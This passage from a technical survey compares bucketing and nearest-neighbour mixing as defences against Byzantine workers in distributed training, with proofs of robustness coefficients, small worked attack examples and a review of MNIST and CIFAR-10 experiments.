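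Bucketing reshuffles the workers in every round, while the buffers keep the same workers until the timer runs out. This is the important difference for heterogeneous data because, as Karimireddy and colleagues point out, it means that the averages in different buffers need not have the same distribution. A buffer whose workers hold only sevens and threes will keep producing an outlier, like the fixed groups that did worse than resampling with Krum. The convergence theorems for the buffered method also require a fixed upper limit on the length of the true gradient, while those in the bucketing paper do not. In the more general of the two theorems for the basic method, the error from heterogeneity grows with the number of parameters $d$.

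Yang and Li tested the method with 30 workers on CIFAR-10 and on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. On CIFAR-10, they used ten buffers with three Byzantine workers and 15 with six, which corresponds to buckets of three and two respectively. The method clearly outperformed Kardam, an earlier asynchronous defence, when attackers sent their gradients reversed and enlarged tenfold. In one such run, Kardam discarded 51% of the Byzantine gradients but also 51% of the honest ones. Against inner-product manipulation and ALIE, the version with worker momentum did considerably better than the one without, except on CIFAR-10 with three ALIE attackers, where the attack was too weak to reveal a difference between the methods. The experiments show that buffers can make asynchronous training robust, but they do not test whether fixed groups can cope with heterogeneity, because Yang and Li always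 divided the training data randomly and equally among the workers.

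## Nearest-neighbour mixing

Nearest-neighbour mixing (NNM), which Allouah and colleagues introduced as an alternative to bucketing, replaces each message with the average of the $n-f$ messages nearest to it, where $n-f$ is the number of honest workers. Bucketing instead averages randomly chosen messages, and its groups must stay small because one forged message can corrupt a whole bucket. A forged message can enter many of the NNM averages, but only if it lies fairly close to the honest messages, and it then makes up only a small part of each average.

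### The algorithm

In each round, the server receives the messages $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and

1. computes the distance between every pair of messages;
2. finds, for each message $x_i$, the set $N_i$ of the $n-f$ messages nearest to it, including $x_i$ itself;
3. averages each of these neighbourhoods, which gives the mixed vectors
$$y_i=\frac1{n-f}\sum_{j\in N_i}x_j;$$
4. passes the $n$ mixed vectors $y_1,\dots,y_n$ to a robust aggregator.

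The server may break ties in any way. Nothing else in the procedure is arbitrary or random, and the workers do nothing differently.

In the earlier example, four honest workers send 1, 2, 3 and 10, and a Byzantine worker sends −266. With $n=5$ and $f=1$, each neighbourhood leaves out one message. All four honest workers leave out −266, so each of their mixed vectors is 4, the honest mean. The Byzantine worker's neighbourhood contains −266, 1, 2 and 3, which average −65. Krum, both medians and the trimmed mean all return 4 after mixing, whereas they return 2 without it.

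A more careful attacker can exploit the mixing. If the fifth worker sends −3, the honest workers at 1, 2 and 3 are closer to −3 than to 10, so they leave out the honest 10 and their mixed vectors become $(1+2+3-3)/4=0.75$. The worker at 10 still leaves out −3 and gets the correct mean of 4, but the aggregator receives four copies of 0.75 and treats the 4 as an outlier. It returns 0.75, which is farther from the honest mean than the 2 that the same rules return without mixing.

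### Why a neighbourhood resembles the honest group

The honest group and any neighbourhood each contain $n-f$ of the $n$ workers, so they differ in at most $f$ members. With 17 workers, four of them Byzantine, each neighbourhood has 13 members, at least nine of them honest. Forged messages can do only limited damage, because each one in a neighbourhood takes the place of an honest message that is at least as far from the neighbourhood's centre. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026), which adapts the method to a robustness definition without squares, calls this the pairing property.

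The effect is strong in the ±1 example that defeated Krum and the medians. Eight honest workers send −1, eight send +1, and one Byzantine worker also sends +1. Without mixing, all three rules return +1, although the honest mean is 0. With mixing, each neighbourhood contains 16 of the 17 messages:

- a worker at −1 leaves out one message of +1, so its mixed vector is 0;
- a worker at +1 leaves out one message of −1, so its mixed vector is $2/16=0.125$.

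The aggregator now chooses between 0 and 0.125. It picks the majority value, 0.125, so the squared error falls from 1 to $1/64$. With more workers and still only one attacker, the error would shrink further.

If the server could identify one honest worker, it would need only the neighbourhood around that worker's message. In networks without a server, each honest worker can build a neighbourhood around its own message. The server cannot identify an honest message, so it must build a neighbourhood around every message and rely on the aggregator to handle those centred on forged ones.

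### The proof in three steps

The first step, the *pivot lemma*, concerns a neighbourhood around any point $\mu$, which need not be a message. Let $N_\mu$ be the set of the $n-f$ messages nearest to $\mu$, let $y_\mu$ be their average, and let $S$ be the honest group. Then

$$\lVert y_\mu-\bar x_S\rVert^2\le\frac{4f}{n-f}\cdot\frac1{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert x_i-\mu\rVert^2.$$

To prove this, subtract the two averages. Messages that belong to both groups cancel. The rest are at most $f$ messages in $N_\mu$ but not in $S$, and equally many in $S$ but not in $N_\mu$. Because the numbers are equal, subtracting $\mu$ from every message changes nothing:

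$$y_\mu-\bar x_S=\frac1{n-f}\Big(\sum_{i\in N_\mu\setminus S}(x_i-\mu)-\sum_{i\in S\setminus N_\mu}(x_i-\mu)\Big).$$

The squared length of a sum of $m$ vectors is at most $m$ times the sum of their squared lengths. Here $m$ is at most $2f$, so

$$\lVert y_\mu-\bar x_S\rVert^2\le\frac{2f}{(n-f)^2}\Big(\sum_{i\in N_\mu\setminus S}\lVert x_i-\mu\rVert^2+\sum_{i\in S\setminus N_\mu}\lVert x_i-\mu\rVert^2\Big).$$

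Neither sum in the bracket can exceed the sum of $\lVert x_i-\mu\rVert^2$ over all of $S$. This holds for the second sum because it covers only part of $S$. The first covers part of $N_\mu$, which contains the $n-f$ messages nearest to $\mu$, so their squared distances cannot add up to more than those of any other $n-f$ messages. This gives the factor of 4.

The second step places the pivot at each honest message in turn. With $\mu=x_i$, the lemma bounds the error of the mixed vector $y_i$ by the average squared distance from $x_i$ to the honest messages. Averaged over all honest $i$, this distance is twice the variance of the honest messages, which turns the 4 into an 8. The average squared error of the honest workers' mixed vectors also splits into their own variance and the squared shift of their mean $\bar y_S$, so that

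$$\underbrace{\frac1{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert y_i-\bar y_S\rVert^2}_{\text{remaining variance}}+\underbrace{\lVert\bar y_S-\bar x_S\rVert^2}_{\text{squared bias}}\le\frac{8f}{n-f}\cdot\frac1{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert x_i-\bar x_S\rVert^2.$$

The bias matters because bringing the vectors closer together is useless if they cluster around the wrong point. In the attack with −3, most of the honest workers' mixed vectors are identical, but they equal 0.75 instead of 4.

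The third step adds the aggregator. Suppose that $F$ is $(f,\kappa)$-robust. Its guarantee allows the $f$ vectors outside $S$ to be anything, so it also covers the mixed vectors that come from Byzantine workers. The output $F(y_1,\dots,y_n)$ therefore has a squared distance from $\bar y_S$ of at most $\kappa$ times the remaining variance. To get from $\bar y_S$ to the true honest mean $\bar x_S$, the proof uses the inequality

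$$\lVert a+b\rVert^2\le\Big(1+\frac1\kappa\Big)\lVert a\rVert^2+(1+\kappa)\lVert b\rVert^2,$$

where $a$ is the aggregator's error and $b$ is the bias. The first term is then at most $(1+\kappa)$ times the remaining variance, and the second is $(1+\kappa)$ times the squared bias. Their sum is exactly what the second step bounds, so $F$ combined with NNM is $(f,\kappa')$-robust with

$$\kappa'\le\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1).$$

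### What the result gives

If $\kappa$ stays below some constant, $\kappa'$ is of order $f/n$, the same order as the lower limit $f/(n-2f)$ for any rule. Krum and both medians meet this condition whenever the Byzantine fraction stays a fixed distance below one half. With 1,000 workers, one of them Byzantine, the proved coefficient of the geometric median falls from 4.0 to 0.04, which is still about 40 times the lower limit of 0.001. The error at which gradient descent stalls shrinks in proportion to the coefficient.

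The inequality holds for every set of messages, whereas the lemma for bucketing holds only on average over the random shuffles. With mini-batches, NNM's training guarantee still holds only in expectation, but the randomness comes from sampling the data and picking the final model.

Because the result requires only that $F$ have a bounded $\kappa$, researchers can apply NNM before existing rules without a new analysis of each. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (2026), for example, applies it before the geometric median, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean.

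NNM cannot recover information that the neighbourhoods leave out. In the earlier example of a single weight in a digit classifier, the two honest workers with sevens send −0.9, the other 18 honest workers send 0.02, and five Byzantine workers copy one of the 18. Each neighbourhood has 20 members. Every message of 0.02 has 22 copies, so its neighbourhood contains no −0.9. The two workers with sevens get the honest mean of −0.072 as their mixed vector, but the aggregator receives 23 vectors of 0.02 alongside these two and still moves the weight the wrong way.

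In a real network, however, NNM measures distances over the whole gradient, so a neighbourhood either includes a worker's whole message or leaves it out. The trimmed mean, by contrast, can discard the same rare worker in one coordinate after another. The neighbourhoods of two workers with different data will often leave out different messages, so a rare class may survive in many of the averages. This could help explain why Allouah and colleagues found that NNM improved the trimmed mean considerably in experiments, even though the trimmed mean's coefficient is already of the best possible order.

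### How good the constants are

The factor of 8 matters for realistic numbers of workers. The table shows the proved coefficients for 17 workers, using Allouah and colleagues' formulas for the rules alone.

| Aggregator | $f=1$, alone | $f=1$, with NNM | $f=4$, alone | $f=4$, with NNM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 0.43 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 11.9 |
| Krum | 6.4 | 3.7 | 8.7 | 23.8 |
| Geometric or coordinate-wise median | 4.6 | 2.8 | 8.3 | 23.0 |

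With one Byzantine worker, mixing improves the guarantees for Krum and the medians. With four, it makes every guarantee in the table worse. The change already comes at two Byzantine workers, where the medians' coefficient rises from 5.3 to 6.7. Rearranging the formula for $\kappa'$ shows that the bound improves only if

$$\frac fn<\frac{\kappa}{8+9\kappa},$$

which is always below one ninth. For the medians the threshold is about 9.4%, and for Krum about 9.8%. For the trimmed mean the bound never improves, because its $\kappa$ is small when Byzantine workers are rare, and the bias alone can then cost as much as $8f/(n-f)$.

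These figures are upper bounds, so a rise from 8.3 to 23 weakens the guarantee but does not show that NNM makes the median worse. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* nevertheless cites the inequality as the condition under which NNM can improve robustness, and concludes that NNM helps when few workers are Byzantine. The paper's own experiments do not support such a narrow conclusion. They used MNIST with 20 workers, with half of the data split in label order and the rest distributed at random. The attack was a strong version of inner-product manipulation, with forged vectors several times as long as the honest mean. Accuracy remained high with NNM even when nine workers (45%) were Byzantine, whereas without mixing it deteriorated once there were more than six.

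In the same experiments, with 30% of the workers Byzantine, NNM helped the geometric median, the trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median when at most 60% of the data was split by label, but all three failed above 80%. The paper attributes this to neighbourhoods that increasingly include forged gradients. When honest workers hold very different data, an honest worker's gradient can be closer to a forged gradient than to another honest one.

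Mixing is harmful on some inputs, as the attack with −3 showed, and a general version of that attack shows that no proof for NNM could lower the factor of 8 below 4. Suppose $n-2f$ honest workers send 0, the other $f$ honest workers send 1, and the Byzantine workers send a value just above −1. Every honest worker at 0 then includes the Byzantine messages in its average and leaves out the honest ones at 1. Its mixed vector is about $-f/(n-f)$, while the honest mean is $+f/(n-f)$. The average squared error of the honest workers' mixed vectors is then about $4f/(n-f)$ times the honest variance.

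On these inputs, the Byzantine workers' mixed vectors coincide with those of the honest workers at 0. Together they form a majority of $n-f$, so Krum, both medians and the trimmed mean all return about $-f/(n-f)$. Dividing the squared error by the honest variance gives

$$\kappa'\ge\frac{4f}{n-2f}$$

for all four rules after mixing, which is four times the general limit. Without mixing, the medians would return 0 and reach that limit exactly. With 17 workers, the true coefficient of the geometric median with NNM thus lies between 0.27 and 2.8 for one Byzantine worker, and between 1.8 and 23 for four. The corresponding ranges without NNM are 1.0 to 4.6 and 1.6 to 8.3. They overlap in both cases, so the known bounds do not settle which version has the better worst case.

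A different mixing step has a better proved constant. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, describe mixing as a correction to each message. The server computes the differences $x_i-x_j$ from one message to all others, combines them with some robust summation rule, and subtracts the result from $x_i$. If the rule adds up the $n-f$ shortest differences and divides by $n-f$, this is NNM. With another summation rule, which they label CS₊, they obtain

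$$\kappa'\le\frac{4f}{n-f}(\kappa+1).$$

For the geometric median with 17 workers, this gives 1.4 at $f=1$ and 11.5 at $f=4$. The bound is now better than the unmixed median's for Byzantine fractions up to about 18%, roughly twice the limit with NNM.

An aggregator combined with a mixing step is itself a robust aggregator, so the server could also mix repeatedly before aggregating. With 17 workers, one of them Byzantine, $8f/(n-f)$ is one half, so each round of NNM turns a coefficient $\kappa$ into $(\kappa+1)/2$. The geometric median's coefficient falls from 4.6 to 2.8, then to 1.9 and 1.4, and approaches 1. If more than one ninth of the workers are Byzantine, the bound grows without limit as rounds are added.

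Gaucher and colleagues also give a rule that needs no mixing. It is a version of centred clipping that resets its radius in every step to the distance of the $2f$-th farthest message, and they prove $\kappa=2f/(n-3f)$ for it when fewer than a third of the workers are Byzantine. With 17 workers, this is 0.14 at $f=1$ and 1.6 at $f=4$, while the four standard rules cannot get below 0.27 and 1.8 after NNM. The clipping rule keeps this advantage whenever fewer than a quarter of the workers are Byzantine. NNM is therefore no longer the best choice on worst-case coefficients alone, though these coefficients have been a poor guide to accuracy in training.

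### Computing cost

NNM takes on the order of $dn^2$ operations per round, because the server compares every pair of messages across all $d$ parameters. There are 136 pairs for 17 workers and about 500,000 for 1,000 workers. Krum and MultiKrum already compare all pairs, so adding NNM does not change the order of the number of operations. The medians need much less computation, so when they are used with many workers, mixing accounts for most of the total.

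Allouah and colleagues point out that some other defences need far more computation. Minimum diameter averaging, for example, searches all groups of $n-f$ messages for the most compact one, and the number of groups can grow exponentially with $n$. NNM's running time is also proportional to $d$, unlike that of spectral methods. For large models, this linear growth in $d$ matters more than the quadratic growth in $n$, because $d$ is usually much larger than $n$.

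They suggest approximate nearest-neighbour search to save time, but adding up $n-f$ vectors for each of $n$ neighbourhoods also takes on the order of $dn^2$ operations. The server could instead compute the sum of all messages once and, for each neighbourhood, subtract the $f$ messages it leaves out, which takes about $dnf$ operations. However, if a forged message is enormous, adding and then subtracting it can wipe out the honest values through rounding errors.

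### Choosing f

The server chooses the neighbourhood size using $f$, which in practice it has to replace with a guess $\hat f$. If $\hat f$ is too low, NNM offers no protection. Suppose that four of 17 workers are Byzantine but the server sets $\hat f = 3$. Each neighbourhood then has 14 members, but only 13 workers are honest, so every neighbourhood contains at least one forged message, however far away it is. If all four attackers send the same huge vector, they pull every mixed vector towards it, and no aggregator can repair the damage.

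Neither median uses $f$ in its calculation, and both tolerate any Byzantine minority on their own. But when NNM is applied first, underestimating $f$ by just one can make them fail.

A guess that is too high costs accuracy but does not remove the protection. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, prove that for $\hat f\ge f$, NNM followed by an $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule has

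$$\kappa'\le\frac{12\hat f}{n-f}(\kappa+1).$$

The constant is 12 instead of 8 because a neighbourhood is now smaller than the honest group. Messages in both get different weights in the two averages, so they no longer cancel, and this adds a third term to the pivot argument.

With 17 workers and one Byzantine worker, the geometric median's guarantee is 2.8 if the server knows $f$ and 16.7 if it prepares for four. Some of this loss is unavoidable. Chen and colleagues also prove that any rule prepared for $\hat f$ Byzantine workers has a coefficient of at least

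$$\frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f}$$

when only $f$ are present. In the example, this limit rises from 0.07 to 0.33. It does not disappear when nobody attacks, because each neighbourhood then leaves out $\hat f$ honest messages for no reason.

Their experiments illustrate both kinds of mistake, though they used the trimmed mean without NNM. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 16 workers, four of which sent random vectors. Under extreme heterogeneity ($\alpha=0.1$), accuracy was 54.6% when the server trimmed for four Byzantine workers, about 11% when it trimmed for three, and 43.7% when it trimmed for seven. With nearly uniform data ($\alpha=10$), trimming for seven instead of four lowered accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points, so overestimating the number of Byzantine workers does much less harm when workers hold similar data.

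## The two methods compared: a small example and the worst case

Bucketing averages randomly chosen groups of messages, while NNM averages messages that lie close together, so an attack that one method handles well can defeat the other. An example with ten workers shows this. Of the eight honest workers, four send +1 and four send −1, so the honest mean is 0 and the honest variance is 1. The two Byzantine workers can send any value.

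### Ten workers and three attacks

The server takes the median of the workers' values, either directly, after bucketing with $s=2$, or after NNM with $f=2$. For an even number of values, the median is the midpoint of the two middle ones. The table gives the squared error when both attackers send the same value. For bucketing, this error is the average over all 945 ways of pairing the ten workers.

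| Both attackers send | Median alone | Bucketing + median | NNM + median | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, copying an honest worker | 1 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| a huge positive value | 1 | 0.54 | 0 | unbounded |
| 2.9 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.34 |

The median alone returns +1 in every row, because six of the ten values are +1 or more.

When the attackers copy +1, the server has six messages of +1 and four of −1. After bucketing, the median of the five averages is 1 only if three buckets contain nothing but +1. This requires the four messages of −1 to pair up with one another, which happens in $15\times3=45$ of the 945 pairings, or one in 21. In all other pairings the median is 0. NNM replaces each message with the average of its eight-member neighbourhood. For a message of +1, the neighbourhood contains six messages of +1 and two of −1, so the average is 0.5. For a message of −1,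 it contains four of each, so the average is 0. Six of the ten mixed vectors are therefore 0.5, and so is the median.

A huge value has no effect on NNM. All eight honest workers leave out both forged messages and obtain 0. Bucketing cannot leave anything out:

- With probability 8/9, the attackers land in different buckets and push two of the five averages to the top. The median is then the largest of the three clean averages, which is 1 in 60% of cases and 0 otherwise.
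- With probability 1/9, they share a bucket. The median is then 1 in 9 of the 105 pairings of the honest workers and 0 in the rest.

Together, these give $\frac89\times0.6+\frac19\times\frac{9}{105}\approx0.54$.

The value 2.9 exploits the way NNM chooses neighbours. It lies 1.9 away from the workers at +1, whereas the workers at −1 are 2 away from them. Each worker at +1 therefore includes both forged messages and leaves out two honest ones, so its mixed vector is

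$$\frac{4\times1+2\times2.9-2\times1}{8}=0.975.$$

The attackers' neighbourhoods contain the same eight values. Six of the ten mixed vectors are therefore 0.975, and so is the median. If the attackers sent 3.1 instead, every honest worker's neighbourhood would exclude them and the error would drop to 0. The attackers therefore need to know how far apart the honest messages are, which the usual threat model allows.

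Bucketing has no such threshold. Any value from 3 upwards does as much damage as a huge one, so the attackers need to know very little. At 2.9 the damage is slightly smaller, because averaging a forged message with −1 gives only 0.95.

Neither method is better against every attack. Bucketing is weak against forged values far from the honest ones, and NNM is weak against forged values just close enough to enter the neighbourhoods. The plain average beats both methods when the attacker copies an honest value, and it beats NNM when the forged value is 2.9, but a single huge value ruins it.

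The one-dimensional example may make NNM look more fragile than it is in a large network. Suppose honest workers' messages lie at equal distances from their mean, in unrelated directions, with variance $V$. Two honest messages are about $\sqrt{2V}$ apart. A forged message at distance $r$ from the mean, in another unrelated direction, is about $\sqrt{V+r^2}$ from each honest message, so it enters every neighbourhood if $r^2<V$. But the two attackers supply only a quarter of each average, so they shift the mixed vectors by at most $r/4$. This adds a squared error of at most $V/16$, or about 0.06 when $V=1$.

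### Errors over many rounds

Training adds up many small steps, so the direction of the errors matters as well as their size. As in the earlier examples, a worker with value $a$ has the loss $(\theta-a)^2/2$, and the honest optimum is $\theta=0$. With a small learning rate, training settles near the aggregator's average output.

When the attackers copy +1, bucketing outputs 1 in one round out of 21 and 0 in the others, so training settles near $1/21$, where the squared gradient is about 0.002. NNM outputs 0.5 in every round, so training settles at 0.5, where the squared gradient is 0.25. With the plain average, training would settle at 0.2, where the squared gradient is 0.04. Bucketing therefore beats the plain average over a whole run, although its expected error in a single round is slightly larger.

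Averaging over rounds helps less when the attackers send a huge positive value, because the errors all point in the same direction. Bucketing then settles near 0.54, with a squared gradient of 0.29, while NNM settles at the optimum. If the attackers send 2.9 instead, bucketing settles near 0.52 and NNM at 0.975.

NNM involves no randomness, which helps when its neighbourhoods exclude the attackers. When they don't, the same error recurs every round, whereas bucketing draws new random buckets each round and can turn part of the error into noise.

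### The same messages with a trimmed mean

The comparison also depends on the aggregator. The trimmed mean with $f=2$ drops the two largest and the two smallest of the ten values. Under all three attacks, this leaves four values of +1 and two of −1, so the squared error is $1/9$, or 0.11. With NNM applied first, the error is 0.11 when the attackers copy +1, 0 when they send a huge value and 0.42 when they send 2.9. In this example, the trimmed mean alone has a smaller worst error than any combination in the table.

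The trimmed mean loses this advantage after bucketing. The server still has to drop two values at each end, but it now has only five values, so only the median remains. The errors are the same as for bucketing with the median: 0.05, 0.54 and 0.49. With 17 workers, four of them Byzantine, and buckets of two, the server drops eight of nine averages and again keeps only the median. Allouah and colleagues note that the trimmed mean and coordinate-wise median give the same result after bucketing in their experiments.

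### Two objections to random buckets

Allouah and colleagues make two general arguments against bucketing. One is that, for any random order the server draws, there is a set of honest messages whose variance bucketing does not reduce at all. They construct this set by giving all the messages within each bucket the same value. Averaging a bucket then changes nothing, so the averages vary as much as the messages did. This works for any bucket size, even without attackers.

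This does not contradict the variance lemma for bucketing, which holds only on average over the random order. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) repeats the objection and adds that rounds where bucketing does not reduce the variance give Byzantine workers a better chance to disrupt training.

How often bucketing fails completely depends on the number of workers. Suppose there are eight honest workers, half at +1 and half at −1, and no attackers. Buckets of two leave the variance unchanged if every worker is paired with another of the same value, which happens in 9 of 105 pairings, or 8.6% of rounds. With 20 such workers, the figure is 0.14%, or about three rounds in a run of 2,000. Partial failures, in which the variance falls by less than half, are more common.

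The other argument is that the Byzantine fraction grows by a factor of $s$ if each Byzantine message lands in a different bucket. For buckets of two, *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* states that this lowers the breakdown point from 0.5 to 0.25.

### How large a bucket can be

A median needs a majority of clean averages. To guarantee one in every round, the server must have more than $2f$ buckets, which means

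$$\lceil n/s\rceil>2f,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad s<\frac{n}{2f}.$$

With 20 workers, this allows a maximum bucket size of nine if there is one Byzantine worker, four if there are two, three if there are three and two if there are four. With five or more Byzantine workers, only $s=1$ is allowed, which means no bucketing.

Allouah and colleagues write the limit on bucket size as $s\le\lfloor n/(2f)\rfloor$, which matches Karimireddy and colleagues' limit unless $2f$ divides $n$. With 20 workers and $f=5$, Allouah and colleagues' formula allows buckets of two, but about 52% of random orders put the five attackers in five different buckets out of ten. If the attackers then all send the same huge value, the median of the ten bucket averages is the midpoint of an honest average and a contaminated one, so it can be arbitrarily large. Karimireddy and colleagues avoid this case by requiring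 that strictly less than half of the buckets be contaminated.

When between a quarter and half of the workers are Byzantine, only NNM of the two methods still changes the messages, but the coefficients proved for aggregation rules with NNM are then worse than those for the same rules without it.

### How often attackers land in separate buckets

The limit on $s$ assumes that no two Byzantine messages share a bucket. This may look like a rare accident, but in small groups it is the usual outcome. Take 20 workers, four of them Byzantine, and buckets of two. The four forged messages can occupy the 20 places in $\binom{20}{4}=4845$ ways. In $\binom{10}{4}\times2^4=3360$ of these, they are all in different buckets. The number of contaminated buckets is therefore

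- four with probability 69%,
- three with probability 30%,
- two with probability 1%.

The mean number of contaminated averages is 3.7 out of ten, close to the worst case of four. So the Byzantine workers, a fifth of the total, contaminate more than a third of the averages in a typical round.

With many workers, the share of contaminated buckets is close to $1-(1-\delta)^s$. For buckets of two, this is below one half when $\delta$ is below about 29%. A large system could therefore slightly exceed the 25% limit and still have a majority of clean buckets in almost every round. But if the attackers send huge vectors, a single round without that majority can destroy the model.

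In *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026) tested a case beyond both limits, with 25 workers, eight of them Byzantine, buckets of two and an approximate geometric median. The Byzantine workers can contaminate up to eight of the 13 buckets. Counting the possible arrangements shows that they contaminate at least seven, a majority, in about 70% of rounds.

Accuracy fell at this level, most of all when the honest workers' data were very different, but training did not collapse. This may be because the attackers sent a limited negative multiple of the honest mean instead of huge vectors. The server's optimiser, Muon, may also have helped, because its steps have a fixed size and even a very large aggregate could not have moved the model far in one round. Without a clean majority, the guarantee no longer holds, but the amount of harm depends on the attack and the optimiser.

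### What the attackers know when the server shuffles

In each round of training, Karimireddy and colleagues have the server draw a new random order after it has received the messages. The objection about variance reverses this sequence, with bad messages chosen for an order that is already fixed. The attackers may know the state of every other worker, but they cannot know an order that the server has yet to draw. They also cannot arrange the honest messages to suit the order, because those messages depend on the data.

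In the ten-worker example, the attackers would do more damage if they could see the order before sending their huge values. If each attacker shares a bucket with a worker at +1, the remaining honest workers are two at +1 and four at −1, so at least one clean bucket averages −1. Huge negative values would then pull the median down to −1. If each shares a bucket with a worker at −1, huge positive values would pull the median up to +1. Choosing the sign to suit the order would raise the average squared error from 0.54 to 0.70. Attackers can do this if the server uses a predictable random seed.

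Other protocols also rely on drawing random numbers late. *Giskard* (2026), a method for private and robust aggregation in large decentralised networks, assigns work to randomly chosen committees. The attacker has to decide which participants to corrupt before an unpredictable seed determines the committees. If a fraction $1/4-\varepsilon$ of all participants is corrupt, the probability that at least a quarter of a committee of $m$ members is corrupt is at most

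$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{2\varepsilon^2m}{3+4\varepsilon}\Big).$$

With 20% corrupt participants, this is about 0.21 for a committee of 1,000 and less than two in ten million for a committee of 10,000. A guarantee based on chance can therefore be nearly as good as a certain one, but only when the group is large, and twenty workers are far too few.

With few workers, bucketing depends instead on the limit on $s$ and on using a new random order each round. As long as most buckets contain only honest messages, each coordinate of the coordinate-wise median stays within the range of those buckets' averages, and hence of the honest messages. An unlucky order can therefore cause a bad step, but not an arbitrarily large one. A bound on the average error is useful because training consists of many rounds.

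Allouah and colleagues nevertheless consider their own guarantee strictly stronger. Bucketing's shuffle adds randomness even when every worker computes its gradient on all its data, whereas NNM's bound then holds with certainty. They also measured the aggregation error in every round of a CIFAR-10 run with 17 workers, two of them Byzantine, and moderate heterogeneity ($\alpha=1$). Relative to the spread of the honest messages, the error was consistently lower and steadier with NNM than with bucketing under both ALIE and inner-product manipulation. The gap persisted throughout training, so occasional unlucky shuffles cannot explain it, and bucketing was also worse in ordinary rounds in this experiment.

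## Head-to-head experiments and what decides them

Allouah and colleagues also trained image classifiers with bucketing and with NNM. The classifiers trained with NNM were usually more accurate, often by a wide margin. That margin depends partly on the bucket size, the attack strength and the method used to score each run.

### Seventeen workers on MNIST

The main experiment used 17 workers, four of them Byzantine, and extreme heterogeneity ($\alpha=0.1$). The workers trained a small convolutional network for 800 rounds, computing each gradient on 25 images and sending momentum vectors with $\beta=0.9$. Bucketing used buckets of two. The table gives the highest test accuracy reached during training, in per cent, averaged over five runs with different random seeds. The last column repeats the lowest of the five averages. Without Byzantine workers, plain averaging reached 98.0%.

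| Aggregator | ALIE | Inner product | Label flipping | Sign flipping | Mimic | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 10.3 | 12.8 | 51.2 | 86.8 | 10.2 |
| with bucketing | 44.8 | 36.1 | 56.2 | 47.5 | 94.9 | 36.1 |
| with NNM | 78.3 | 70.1 | 93.1 | 82.4 | 97.7 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | 92.0 | 65.6 | 93.9 | 57.9 | 96.9 | 57.9 |
| with bucketing | 39.8 | 44.7 | 96.2 | 91.3 | 97.7 | 39.8 |
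| with NNM | 81.3 | 75.3 | 94.2 | 86.3 | 97.2 | 75.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 68.7 | 19.5 | 33.3 | 28.0 | 64.0 | 19.5 |
| with bucketing | 55.9 | 42.8 | 70.2 | 51.0 | 94.4 | 42.8 |
| with NNM | 80.5 | 75.2 | 93.4 | 85.1 | 97.4 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 76.2 | 70.0 | 36.9 | 27.5 | 89.8 | 27.5 |
| with bucketing | 55.9 | 42.8 | 70.2 | 51.0 | 94.4 | 42.8 |
| with NNM | 79.0 | 79.9 | 94.8 | 84.8 | 96.0 | 79.0 |

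NNM improved accuracy in 19 of the 20 combinations of aggregation rule and attack. Bucketing improved it in 14 and lowered it in six, five of them under ALIE or inner-product manipulation. For the geometric median, bucketing lowered worst-case accuracy from 57.9% to 39.8%.

With NNM, the choice of rule hardly matters. Average accuracy over the five attacks is between 84% and 87% for all four rules, whereas without pre-aggregation it ranges from 34% for Krum to 81% for the geometric median. This fits the theory, in which NNM gives every rule with a bounded coefficient the same order of error. But the attacks still do considerable harm even with NNM. The highest worst-case accuracy, 79.0% for the trimmed mean with NNM, is 19 points below the accuracy of training without attackers.

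NNM's lead does not hold for the geometric median, which did best with no pre-aggregation under ALIE, at 92.0%, and with bucketing under label flipping, sign flipping and mimic. Some of these differences are too small to be reliable. With five runs each, bucketing's two-point lead under label flipping is about one standard error, and its half-point lead under mimic is less than one. Its five-point lead under sign flipping is about two standard errors. Under ALIE, the lead of no pre-aggregation over NNM is about 2.4 standard errors, and NNM's lead over bucketing is more than six.

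A defender who expects only broken hardware or wrong labels could therefore reasonably choose the geometric median with bucketing, which stays above 91% in the three tests without a tuned attack. Allouah and colleagues argue that defences should be judged by their worst case, because a defence can do well against one attack and fail against another. This standard is appropriate when the attacker can choose the attack after learning which defence the server uses.

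### CIFAR-10 and larger Byzantine minorities

On CIFAR-10, Allouah and colleagues trained a larger convolutional network for 2,000 rounds with batches of 50 images. They used moderate ($\alpha=1$) and low ($\alpha=10$) heterogeneity, and left out $\alpha=0.1$ because this dataset is harder. Their main comparison has two Byzantine workers out of 17.

Bucketing and NNM differed most under ALIE. At $\alpha=1$, both medians with bucketing ended near 10% accuracy, the same as random guessing among ten classes. Krum with bucketing did better, but its accuracy was lower and varied more between runs than that of any NNM combination. Under label flipping, every combination reached good accuracy, and NNM's only advantage was speed. At $\alpha=10$, training with NNM almost matched training without attackers. The other three attacks gave results similar to label flipping.

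The low-heterogeneity run under ALIE is the most informative because it shows that differences between honest workers' data cannot be the main reason bucketing failed here. When the workers' data became more alike, accuracy with NNM rose considerably, but the coordinate-wise median with bucketing stayed at 10% and the geometric median with bucketing barely reached 30%. The main plots omit the rules without pre-aggregation, so they do not show whether bucketing caused the collapse or only failed to prevent it.

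The per-round measurements in the previous section come from the same setting, with two Byzantine workers and $\alpha=1$. They show that bucketing's lower accuracy coincided with a larger error in estimating the honest mean.

The appendix has MNIST runs with six and eight Byzantine workers out of 17, where eight is the largest possible minority. In both cases, the bucket size limit $\lfloor n/(2f)\rfloor$ is 1, so "bucketing" applies the aggregation rule to the original messages, and the runs only compare NNM with no pre-aggregation. The runs with six Byzantine workers use $\alpha=1$ and $\alpha=10$, and those with eight use only $\alpha=10$, so none of them combines a large Byzantine minority with extreme heterogeneity.

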